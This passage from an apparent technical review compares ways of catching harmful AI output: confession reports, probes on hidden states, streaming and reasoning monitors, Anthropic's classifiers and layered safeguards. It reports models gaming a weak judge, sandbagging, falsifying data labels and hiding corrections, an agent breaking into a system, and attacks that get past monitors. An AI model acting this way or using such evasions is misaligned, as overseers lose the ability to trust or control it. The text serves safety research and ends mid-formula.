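This isn't clear evidence that Astra knowingly broke a rule, because it also often reasoned, correctly, that its environment might be simulated. But it does show that mentioning a limit in the reasoning is a poor sign that the model will respect it.

Future models may also write less reasoning to check. OpenAI found that Astra's chains of thought are shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, and that Astra can do much more without any reasoning. This gives external monitors less reasoning to read. It is unknown whether it also weakens the model's own check, and Astra broke fewer restrictions than its predecessor in most of OpenAI's tests.

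### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 Thinking first answers, then writes a report, called a confession, in response to a system message. In the confession, the model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have followed, records whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

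The method depends on keeping two rewards apart. If $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $c$ the confession, then

$$\text{reward for } y = R(x, y), \qquad \text{reward for } c = H(x, y, c)$$

where $R$ covers the usual goals, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and $H$ covers only the honesty and completeness of the confession. A model that cheats on a programming test and admits it keeps whatever it earned by cheating and also earns the reward for honesty. If the admission lowered $R$, the model would have a reason to hide the cheating.

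A judge model scores the confession without knowing the right answer, so the model might learn to deceive it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty will usually be easier. Confessing pays whenever

$$P(\text{judge accepts a true admission}) > P(\text{judge accepts a false denial})$$

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a fake solution, so faking it earns more reward on average. Afterwards, the model can easily show how it cheated and the judge can easily check this, so the judge may accept an admission far more than 50% of the time.

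An experiment with a weak judge supports the argument. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to fool it by writing the required number after each sentence. For example, one sentence marked "(12)" has 11 words. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers. The same judge also graded the confessions, but they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

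The inequality also implies that the method could fail on subtle violations. A miscounted sentence is easy to demonstrate, but when the judge would almost never find the violation, a false denial succeeds almost every time, and the model gains little or nothing by admitting the violation.

### Which violations go unreported

In tests OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all responses. This figure can't be compared with another check's miss rate, which is the share of violations that go unreported. The miss rate for confessions is 4.4% divided by the share of responses that contained a violation, so confessions missed 8.8% of violations if half the responses contained one, and 44% if a tenth did.

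Almost all of the misses came from what OpenAI calls genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its mistake. Few of the misses therefore seem to have been deliberate deception, but confessions are less useful when the model doesn't detect its own violation. A model that has wrongly concluded that a thief is a security professional would probably report that it had followed the rules. The model also confesses in the same conversation as its answer, where models tend to judge their own actions leniently. Barak and colleagues suggest that access to the model's earlier internal states might make its confessions more accurate, but they hadn't yet compared confessions about the model's own answers with confessions about another model's.

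Their follow-up used a somewhat improved version of the training and compared confessions before and after it. When the model had misbehaved, training made it much more likely to name the instruction it had broken, where before it had often said it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model read that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, it more often failed to confess fully on this test. In most of these cases it admitted to giving wrong answers but left out the more worrying fact that it had done so to stay under the limit.

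A confession may also leave out a problem that its fixed format doesn't cover. Barak and colleagues point out that a chain of thought is more likely to reveal something nobody thought to look for.

As of September 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra mentions confessions only as one possible way to keep models monitorable in the future. The card also describes a test by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. When asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction.

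OpenAI says that confessions don't prevent bad behaviour. An operator could try to use them for prevention by withholding each answer until the model has reported on it. The user would have to wait for the whole answer and the report. The operator would also have to keep blocked answers out of training, because if a confession could lower the reward for the answer, the rewards for the answer and the confession would no longer be separate. Even if they stayed separate, the model might be less candid when a confession has consequences, since Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its replies.

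Once an agent has sent a message or broken into a system, a confession can only help people find out sooner. Anthropic discovered the break-in by the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 about seven months after it happened, but a report requested at the end of the run might have revealed it the same day. Such a report would probably have helped less in the run where Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as simulated, because the model might not have confessed to anything.

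## Reading the model's own judgement from its hidden states

A confession only helps if the model writes down what it did wrong, but an operator with access to the hidden states can look for signs of a violation that the model never states. *Any-Depth Alignment* tests this approach on unfinished responses, using the tokens that normally open a reply.

### A second header in the middle of a response

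Every reply opens with a marker that the researchers call the assistant header. It includes the word "assistant" in Llama 3.1 and "model" in Gemma 2. Models learn most of their refusals directly after this header, so the researchers reasoned that inserting it again partway through a response might restore the tendency to refuse.

The second header ends the old message and begins a new one. The model no longer has a half-finished sentence to complete, and a refusal is again a likely opening. It also has more evidence than before it replied. For example, a request for a story about a chemist may look harmless until the response starts to list quantities. In Llama 3.1, the hidden states of harmful and harmless conversations overlapped at the first header but separated at later inserted headers as the response grew. At the last generated token, they became more mixed as the response grew.

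The simpler version of the method uses a trial continuation. Every 100 tokens or so, the software copies the conversation, adds the header and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software stops the original response and returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards the trial, and the original response continues. This version needs no training, but it works only if the model refuses when it starts afresh.

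In the other version, the software runs the header through the model without generating any text, then uses a linear probe to classify the hidden state of one header token at a middle layer. If the probe flags the text as harmful, the software stops the response.

The researchers trained and validated the probe on 33,000 responses, of which 11,000 were harmful. They cut each response to 500 tokens and inserted the header every 25 tokens. This gave 20 hidden states per response, or 600,000 for training and 60,000 for validation. Probes at the header classified more than 99.5% of the validation examples correctly across model families, but probes at the last generated token did substantially worse.

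The harmless responses came from WildJailbreak and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The source of the harmful ones is less clear. The paper's main text names only these two datasets and calls the later tests out of distribution, but according to an appendix, a jailbroken GPT model wrote the harmful responses. Such a model also wrote the prefills for the main test, so if the appendix is right, the probe may have partly learned to recognise one model's writing. The harmful responses printed in the paper all open with almost the same promise of a very detailed guide.

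The training also seems to have labelled every sampled point in a harmful response as harmful, even at token 25, when the response may contain little more than that promise. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticises this shortcut in other detectors because it marks harmless early text as unsafe. The ADTGuard detector instead uses its own scores from the previous training round to estimate where the harm begins in each response.

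### Prefills of up to 2,500 tokens

For the main test, the jailbroken GPT model answered harmful requests from four benchmarks, with answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. The researchers used the first part of each answer as a prefill. The table gives results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 tokens. "Deeper safety training" means fine-tuning on recovery examples like those of Qi and colleagues. Llama Guard 4 and Granite Guardian are external monitors from Meta and IBM. The last column shows how often each method refused or flagged the harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts in XSTest.

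| Method | Stopped, AdvBench | Stopped, HEx-PHI | Objected, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.4% | 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Deeper safety training | 58.1% | 47.0% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model if its response was harmful | 99.2% | 95.0% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 93.0% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian | 99.6% | 95.6% | 8.6% |
| Trial continuation | 90.8% | 79.2% | 6.2% |
| Probe at the header | 100.0% | 99.7% | 0.4% |

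Here "base model" means the ordinary chat version with no added defence. The probe stayed near 100% on all the open-weight models tested, with prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. On seven ordinary benchmarks of maths, code and knowledge, it flagged at most 0.3% of Gemma's responses, except on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, where it flagged 1.8%.

On XSTest, the probe fired on 0.4% of responses, but a user would see more refusals than that. Gemma would still refuse about 14% of these prompts by itself, and the probe would add very little. The XSTest column counts the model's own refusals only for the two models without a separate check. For the other methods, it counts responses on which the check fired.

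The researchers also tested Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025. Anthropic's interface doesn't expose hidden states, so they could only use the trial continuation. They imitated the header by adding an extra assistant message containing the single word "assistant". As the prefills grew longer, Claude's refusal rate fell to between 0% and 15%, but with the extra message it was at least 90% at every length.

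### Harmful text that the models wrote themselves

All the prefills were off-policy. Earlier off-policy tests made both reset training and models' ratings of their own actions look better than they were, so the 99.2% result from asking the model directly could well be lower on text the model wrote itself.

Attacks on the prompt provide an on-policy test, because the tested model writes the harmful response itself. The researchers used GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP. In the last two, another language model keeps rewriting the request. They checked each response every 25 tokens. The table gives attack success rates on 50 AdvBench requests, averaged over the four attacks.

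| Model | No defence | Asking the model | Trial continuation | Probe | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 62.5% | 31.5% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 35.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

The probe also works on text the models wrote themselves. Its average over the five models is 2.5%, which matches the paper's claim of less than 3%. On JailbreakBench, a second set of requests, the average is 5.2%. Granite Guardian, an external monitor, did better than the probe on four of the five models on the first set and on all five on JailbreakBench, although the paper describes the probe as matching or outperforming strong external monitors.

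Asking models to judge their own text worked almost perfectly for three of them but badly for Qwen and Ministral. Leniency towards their own text may have contributed, but these two were also the easiest to attack, so weaker safety training could explain the difference just as well.

An attack counted as successful if no check fired anywhere in the response, so a harmless response that the probe correctly did not flag would count as a success for the attacker. A check that fired at token 500 counted as stopping the attack completely, even if the user had already received 499 tokens of instructions. The figures measure detection, not how much harmful text would have reached a user.

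None of the attacks was optimised against the probe, so an adaptive attack might succeed more often. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* suggests that this risk is real. In that paper, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) test probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their selected probe missed 8.6% of short, plain requests but 42.5% after Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten them as stories. They conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. However, their probes examined only prompts, and a disguised request may still lead to an openly harmful response.

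### Fine-tuning and cost

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new purpose, which can weaken its safety training even when the examples are harmless. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers, cut the refusal rate of a Gemma model with deeper safety training from 90% to 10% after 100-token prefills. The probe still stopped more than 99% of prefilled responses after 1,000 steps. When the fine-tuning examples were harmful, it stopped about 90% on Gemma and almost all on Llama-2.

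The probe was much less reliable against prompt attacks on the fine-tuned Gemma. AutoDAN succeeded 2% of the time before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, it succeeded despite the probe 34% to 50% of the time, depending on the number of steps. TAP reached 26%. Running the header check with the original weights reduced AutoDAN's success rate to between 16% and 38%. On Llama-2, AutoDAN's success rate never exceeded 4% after the same fine-tuning.

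Oddly, fine-tuning Gemma on harmful examples did less damage: AutoDAN succeeded 6% to 20% of the time. The paper doesn't explain this. Alpaca's answers tend to be short, so the model fine-tuned on it may have written shorter responses, with fewer points at which the probe could fire. An operator who fine-tunes a model should test the probe again, and should include attacks other than prefills, because prefills alone could make it look safe.

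The probe needs little extra computation because the software has already processed the response and stored the results. Each check takes about as much computation as generating one more token. On models with about eight billion parameters, a check took roughly 25 milliseconds regardless of the response's length. An external monitor that reread a 10,000-token response took nearly 500 milliseconds and used 938 MB of extra memory, compared with 2–3 MB for the header. A monitor designed for streaming could store its own intermediate results, so the gap could be smaller.

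With a check every 25 tokens, the probe adds about 4% to the tokens the model processes. The trial continuation can add up to 80%, because each check may generate 20 tokens. Checking every 100 tokens lowers these figures to 1% and 20%, but a user could receive up to 100 harmful tokens between checks unless the operator holds them back.

### Other probes on unfinished responses

The experimental results in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, June 2026) can't count as a replication of the finding that probing during the response stops prefill attacks. The paper reported that a probe on the first few generated tokens reduced the success of a standard set of prefills to 0 out of 40 on each of seven models. According to a note added in November, errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's experimental results unsupported.

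*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) provides better evidence. It tests probes on responses that Qwen2.5-32B wrote itself, without an inserted header. Qwen3Guard is a separate model that reads the text.

| Monitor | Harmful responses caught | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 61.8% | 14.5% |
| Probe averaged over all tokens so far | 90.8% | 8.1% |
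| Probe averaged over a moving window | 91.3% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 94.8% | 5.8% |

The weak result for the last token agrees with *Any-Depth Alignment*. But averaging over a window of tokens corrected much of this weakness, so a header may not be necessary. Comparing the two methods would require testing both on the same responses.

In the tests on Gemini, a simple probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 13.7% of short attack requests but 99.1% of those in very long prompts full of code, because the harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones. A more complex probe with a moving window missed only 3.0%. Reading a single header token avoids the averaging, but the model then has to carry the relevant information forward to that token. It did so over 2,500 tokens of harmful text. One harmful paragraph in a very long and otherwise harmless response would be a harder test.

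### Whether the model knows

*Any-Depth Alignment* concludes that aligned models "inherently know" when they are writing something harmful. The probe's accuracy shows only that a classifier trained on labelled examples can detect harmful text from the hidden states, which could be true even if the model didn't use that information.

A probe may also detect little more than the wording of the text. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with more than 98% accuracy, but simple classifiers based on word counts often did almost as well. They then replaced the harmful part of each prompt but kept its structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these prompts as harmful, with accuracy between 8% and 37%. When the researchers rephrased the harmless prompts,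 accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found a lower rate, with probes flagging 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and concludes that such probes "only partly" go beyond the wording. The header probe's rate of 0.4% is far better, though it had an easier task, because a question about how to kill a Python process sounds alarming but the answer is plainly about software.

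Another possibility is that a probe reads whether the model is about to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, describe a probe's score for a prompt $x$ as a mixture:

$$s(x) = a\,J(x) + b\,P(x) + \varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is a judgement of how harmful the request is, $P$ is the model's tendency to refuse it, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If the score depends mostly on $P$, an attack that gets the model to comply also lowers the score, so the probe fails when the model does.

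Harmful requests are usually also the ones that models refuse, which makes $J$ and $P$ hard to separate. Mishra and colleagues therefore looked at prompts on which two models, A and B, disagreed. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which A's score predicts A's own refusals on these prompts, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for B. Then

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

B answered every prompt that A refused. If both scores depend on the text in the same way, any success in predicting A's refusals is an equal failure in predicting B's, so $\Pi$ is zero. If each score follows its own model's decisions, $\Pi$ is positive.

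They applied this to Latent Guard, an earlier detector that compares a prompt's hidden states with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. The median $\Pi$ was 0.04 at the end of the user's instruction and 0.23 at the last token of the assistant header. The latter is about half the $\Pi$ of the model's own probability of opening with a refusal, so at the header, Latent Guard largely detects what the model is going to do.

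On reworded prompts, it also caught 44% of the harmful ones at the header, while the models refused 32%, with the same number of false alarms. But part of this gain came from refusals that the keyword search had missed. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

The probe in *Any-Depth Alignment* also reads the header, but its results suggest that it detects more than a coming refusal. On Ministral, 60% of attacks got past the trial continuation, in which the model had a chance to refuse, but only 2% got past the probe. This may be because the probe was trained on hundreds of thousands of examples labelled by harm, whereas Latent Guard was trained on prompts that the model had refused or answered. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, probes at the header followed the model's decisions less closely when they were trained on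 more examples labelled by harm.

A probe that doesn't depend on the model's decision may still detect only what is evident from the text. Mishra and colleagues' best probes, applied at the end of the instruction, ranked reworded prompts about as well as ordinary text classifiers trained on the same examples (AUROC 0.81 for both). *Any-Depth Alignment* doesn't compare its probe with a text classifier. If one trained on the same 30,000 responses also stopped nearly every prefill, we would learn little from the probe's accuracy about the model that wrote the responses.

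An experiment by Guan and colleagues suggests that a probe may not need the hidden states of the model that wrote the response. They fed responses from a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B into the larger Qwen2.5-32B and applied a probe to the larger model, which made the probe part of an external monitor. Blocking the flagged responses reduced attack success from 50.0% to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4%.

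The trial continuation is a weaker filter than the probe but better evidence that a model has a judgement of its own, because the model itself refused after reading the harmful text, without a classifier trained on labelled responses. Gemma 2's internal activations also suggest this. Seven features linked to refusal were almost inactive throughout a harmful response and became active at the inserted header. However, this was only one example, and the tool that identified the features had been trained on the version of Gemma without chat training.

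Even so, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma refused only after software had interrupted them. For the probe, the researchers also supplied the labels, chose the layer and set the stopping rule. These results therefore only weakly support the claim that a model can monitor itself.

An operator who wants to block harmful responses can mostly ignore which signal the probe reads and measure how many violations it catches and how many harmless responses it blocks. But the signal affects where the probe is likely to fail. A probe that has learned an author's style may miss the same instructions written in a different style, and one that detects the model's plan to refuse will miss a violation when the model has no such plan.

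## What an external monitor sees and where an internal check can add to it

An operator who already runs an external monitor may have little use for a probe or for a model that deletes its own violations. That depends on what the monitor misses, which depends on what it reads and when.

### Prompts, finished replies and streamed text

A monitor that reads only the prompt can block a request before the model has written anything, and the user has to wait for only one check. It can't catch a violation that the user didn't ask for, such as a staff phone number in an answer about school tours. A disguised request may also look harmless until the model answers it.

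A monitor that reads the finished reply can judge all the text, but the operator must either hold the reply back until the check is done or show it unchecked. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way around this choice. Its monitor, a fine-tuned four-billion-parameter model, rereads the reply at the end of each sentence. The software shows a sentence only after the monitor has passed it. The language model writes the next sentence in the meantime, so the user is always about one sentence behind.

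They simulated the delays for replies averaging 160 tokens in 16 short pieces, with 36 milliseconds per check. The last column below is calculated from the same averages at 80 tokens per second.

| When the monitor runs | Time added to the whole reply | Wait for the first words |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after the whole reply | 36 ms | about 2 s |
| After each sentence, while the model pauses | 576 ms | about 0.16 s |
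| After each sentence, while the model continues | 36 ms | about 0.16 s |

At 320 tokens per second, the model writes a sentence faster than the monitor can check one, and the parallel version adds 102.5 milliseconds.

On average across five benchmarks, the monitor caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within their first two sentences and wrongly stopped 7.41% of safe ones. An operator could hardly accept that rate of false stops, but it should be lower on ordinary traffic, because the safe replies in these benchmarks often answer harmful or harmful-sounding prompts.

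A streaming monitor also has to judge unfinished text. The words "To build a bomb, first you must" don't contain any instructions yet. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, therefore trained a monitor to forecast where a reply is heading. Given a prompt $x$ and the first $t$ tokens of a reply, it estimates

$$V(x, y_{:t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y}}\big[\,h(x,\; y_{:t} \oplus \tilde{y})\,\big]$$

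where $\tilde{y}$ is a possible continuation and $h$ is the score, from 0 to 1, that a safety judge gives the completed reply. To produce training targets, the researchers had four models write four continuations each and averaged the judge's scores. An opening that usually leads to harmless text gets a low score, even if the reply it came from turned out to be harmful.

The largest version flagged 92.6% of 813 harmful replies by the end of the first harmful sentence, flagged 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. Because a flag may come only at the end of that sentence, the operator would still need to hold back a sentence to keep it from the user. The first harmful sentence was the opening sentence in 91% of the replies, so the test is a poor guide to how well the monitor catches violations deep in a long answer. In a separate test, it flagged 4.5% of harmless replies that resemble harmful ones.

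### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published figures based on real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two fine-tuned language models. One reads the prompt. The other reads the reply and estimates after every token whether the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the software stops the stream. Another model generated the training examples, which were sample conversations based on a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

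Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. A later version, built to block information about chemical weapons, stopped more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, while the model's own safety training stopped 14%. This version refused an extra 0.38% of a sample of real conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

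A streaming monitor also depends on the software around it. One bug delivered up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which made it seem that a tester had found a universal jailbreak.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless text, which the prompt classifier missed, or have the model answer in coded language, which the reply classifier couldn't interpret without the prompt. They replaced both classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the prompt. This took more compute, so they added a less compute-intensive classifier in front of it to pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe on Claude's hidden states. When its score is high enough, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5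 reads the exchange, and the verdict combines the two scores.

The table compares the four versions. A high-risk attack is one that got substantial answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | High-risk attacks found | Attempts by testers | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
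| Cheap classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the reduction in compute, since the probe sent only about 5.5% of traffic to the compute-intensive second-stage classifier. The gain in robustness over the third system is much less certain. At that system's rate, testers would have found about 1.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be chance.

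The paper compares the final 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement in refusals look larger than it does in the table. The final version refused slightly more than the two before it, though the measurements came from different periods. The 0.05% comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. A shadow deployment normally scores real traffic without acting on it. The figure isn't a false-stop rate, since some of the flagged requests were presumably real attacks. It also doesn't measure recall, because nobody knows how many violations in that traffic went unflagged.

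Google has tested a similar combination for requests about cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Their work informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

### Monitors that read the reasoning

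A monitor can also read the chain of thought before the model gives an answer. In *Beyond Content Safety*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used an off-the-shelf language model as the monitor, Gemini 3 Flash in the main tests. It reads each reasoning step along with the earlier ones and stops the reasoning at the first step it flags as unsafe. On 600 flawed chains of thought, it found the first bad step 92% of the time. It wrongly stopped 2.07% of the sound chains in one set and 5.75% in another. An attack that plants misleading steps succeeded against DeepSeek-V3.2 89% of the time without the monitor and 0.5% with it.

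"Unsafe" here covers misread questions, bad logic, wrong arithmetic and endless loops, so the monitor would pass a model that reasoned soundly towards a harmful answer. A monitor with the same design could presumably check for policy violations. The excuses that models invent for suspicious users would be an obvious target, because they appear in plain words before the answer.

On grade-school maths, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 0.86 times as long with the monitor as without it. The researchers think this is because the monitor cut some chains short. Checking itself still takes time, because every step requires another call to a language model.

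The monitor also needs the raw reasoning, which some commercial services don't show to customers. GPT-6 Astra's short chains of thought would give the monitor less to read.

### Information that isn't in the text

An internal check could help by using information in the hidden states that never reaches the text. The most relevant evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who used the probe and two external classifiers of different sizes to score about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. The probe's ranking of the exchanges agreed less with the larger classifier's ranking than the smaller classifier's did. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores.

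This is direct evidence that a probe can add something to an external classifier. It is weaker evidence of hidden information, because the probe also works differently from the classifiers. Two language models fine-tuned on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, so almost any different kind of detector might complement them. Guan and colleagues' experiment with two Qwen models suggests that a probe on a second model that only reads the reply might help as much. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

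However, an input that misleads the model may also mislead its check. Kramár and colleagues' test with attack requests disguised as stories gives some direct evidence of this, since their probe's miss rate rose to 42.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model whose hidden states the probe read, missed 20.7% of the same prompts when asked to classify them, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 33.9%. On a set of publicly known jailbreaks, though, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. So disguises also work on models that read only the text, and which check is more robust depends on the disguise.

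Agents may be more exposed to this problem. When Claude Mythos 5 convinced itself that a real maintainer was simulated, a probe would have read hidden states that included this belief. A separate monitor with independent evidence, such as a record of which network connections were live, would not need to rely on the agent's account. This is an inference, because nobody has published a probe's scores for that run.

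### Stopping an agent before it acts

With an agent, the check has to finish before a tool call takes effect. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe they built for this purpose on Beam, a model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe updates a running summary at every token, so its score can reflect earlier messages. They labelled each request, action or explanation separately. A single labelled passage could include both a tool call and the reasoning that led to it, so the probe could learn to flag misuse during the reasoning.

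In one simulated session, a user told an agent to overwrite a company's billing records and described this as routine offboarding. The probe flagged the request and the passage containing the agent's reasoning and tool call. Kimi K3, a language model used as a text monitor, flagged neither.

On the full test set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%. Both were set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, and the probe flagged 5.44% of harmless sessions in the test set. The gap in detection doesn't show that hidden states contain more information than the text, because the probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages about cyber misuse, while Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model with a prompt. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, Kimi K3 raised fewer false alarms, flagging 0.03% of sessions while the probe flagged 0.56%.

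The researchers also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. Counting flagged attacks as blocked lowered the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacks were developed without the probe in place, so an adaptive attack might do better. A flag also counted even if it came at the end of the turn, when an agent might already have run a tool. Most flags came before the answer began, though.

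An external monitor can also prevent a tool call if the software holds the call until the monitor has read it. The probe adds speed, because its score is ready soon after each token. When the probe shared the model's graphics processors and 64 people used the system at once, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. With an extra processor for the probe, output fell by 0.6%.

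### Repair, cost and private copies

An internal check can repair a response instead of blocking it, as RLBF does when it deletes a passage and continues. The RLBF results are direct evidence that this works in small models, but external systems can repair responses too. In *PolicyMem* (Bei, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an assessor judges the response and identifies the rules it seems to break. A second model uses those rules to rewrite the response, and the assessor checks the new version. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the user gets a refusal. Each attempt requires another response, whereas an RLBF model can delete twelve tokens and continue. Neither approach repairs a violation that its check doesn't recognise.

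Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with four billion parameters. But a probe works only with the model it was built for. Fine-tuning that model can weaken both its safety training and the probe, as happened with Gemma in the tests of *Any-Depth Alignment*. It doesn't change the weights of an external monitor, which can read text from any model, though a fine-tuned model might write in a style that the monitor hasn't seen.

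Many people run open-weight models on their own computers with no external monitor. A model that can backtrack could still do so there, although the user's software would have to remove the deleted text. This could help a school that runs its own tutoring model and wants to avoid accidental violations, but that benefit is untested, because the backtracking tests used attacks and harmful prompts, not ordinary use without a monitor. Backtracking wouldn't stop someone who wants the harmful text, because anyone with the weights can block the deletion signal, as Sel and colleagues did in their own test, or remove the behaviour by fine-tuning.

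### Deleted drafts

An internal check can also make an external monitor less effective. Suppose someone sends 40 disguised requests for weapon instructions. Each time, the model starts to comply, deletes what it has written and refuses. A monitor that checks only the final text finds 40 refusals. If the disguise also gets past the prompt monitor, the operator has no sign that anyone is attacking the system.

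Deleting a response before a monitor reads it may remove the best evidence of an attack. Cunningham and colleagues found that requests scattered through harmless text often became detectable only after the model began to respond, because the response put the pieces back together. Repeated attempts also matter because one may eventually succeed, as Zhang and colleagues showed in tests with ten samples per prompt.

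Operators should therefore log deletions. A useful record would contain the prompt, the deleted text, the point at which the model deleted it and the category of violation, if the model gives one. The external monitor could then read the draft as well as the final response, and several deletions from one account could prompt a review. Operators could also use the log to measure how often the model deletes harmless text. The log would contain dangerous instructions and private information, so the operator would have to restrict access and delete old records. This recommendation is based on reasoning about how these systems work, and the example of 40 requests is invented.

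### Monitors with the same training

An external monitor can make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Anthropic fine-tuned its classifiers from Claude models and used them to guard other Claude models. If the developer's training data describe a dangerous procedure as harmless, both the model and its monitor may learn to treat it as harmless.

Labels can also pass errors from one model to another. Cunningham and colleagues trained their experimental probe on scores from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, so the probe could have learned that classifier's mistakes. Kavumba and colleagues scored their sample continuations with the safety model Qwen3Guard. If an operator also used an RLBF model's critic as the external monitor, a violation that the critic consistently misses could pass both checks.

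The rankings from Anthropic's probe and classifiers show that two checks can differ even when they share training data, but not how often both miss the same violation. An operator could reduce the number of violations both miss by choosing a monitor from another developer, or by labelling some of the monitor's training data independently. Neither step guarantees different mistakes, since developers often train on much of the same public text.

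## How to measure the safety an internal check adds

If an operator already runs an external monitor, an internal check helps only with the violations the monitor misses. The internal check's recall doesn't show how many of those it catches, because recall also counts violations the monitor would have blocked anyway.

### What gets past both checks

Let $v$ be the share of requests for which the model's draft violates the policy, and $m$ the monitor's miss rate on those drafts. With the monitor alone, a share $v\,m$ of requests ends with a violation reaching the user. Now let $c$ be the internal check's miss rate among the violations that the monitor missed. With both checks running,

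$$\text{remaining harm} = v\,m\,c$$

and subtracting this from $v\,m$ gives

$$\text{added safety} = v\,m\,(1-c)$$

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for adding one safeguard to another. If a model deletes a violation and then writes a new one that reaches the user, that also counts as a miss in $c$.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 violating drafts. The monitor misses 100 of them, and the internal check catches 800 of the 1,000. The table shows two ways this could happen.

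| Errors of the two checks | Internal check catches, of the 900 the monitor caught | Internal check catches, of the 100 the monitor missed | Violations delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 720 | 80 | 20 |
| Heavily overlapping | 790 | 10 | 90 |

The internal check catches 800 drafts either way, but it adds eight times as much safety when the errors are independent. A check with 80% recall could catch all of the monitor's misses or none of them.

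The overlap can also be written as a correlation. If $u$ is the internal check's miss rate on all violating drafts and $\rho$ the correlation between the two checks' misses, then

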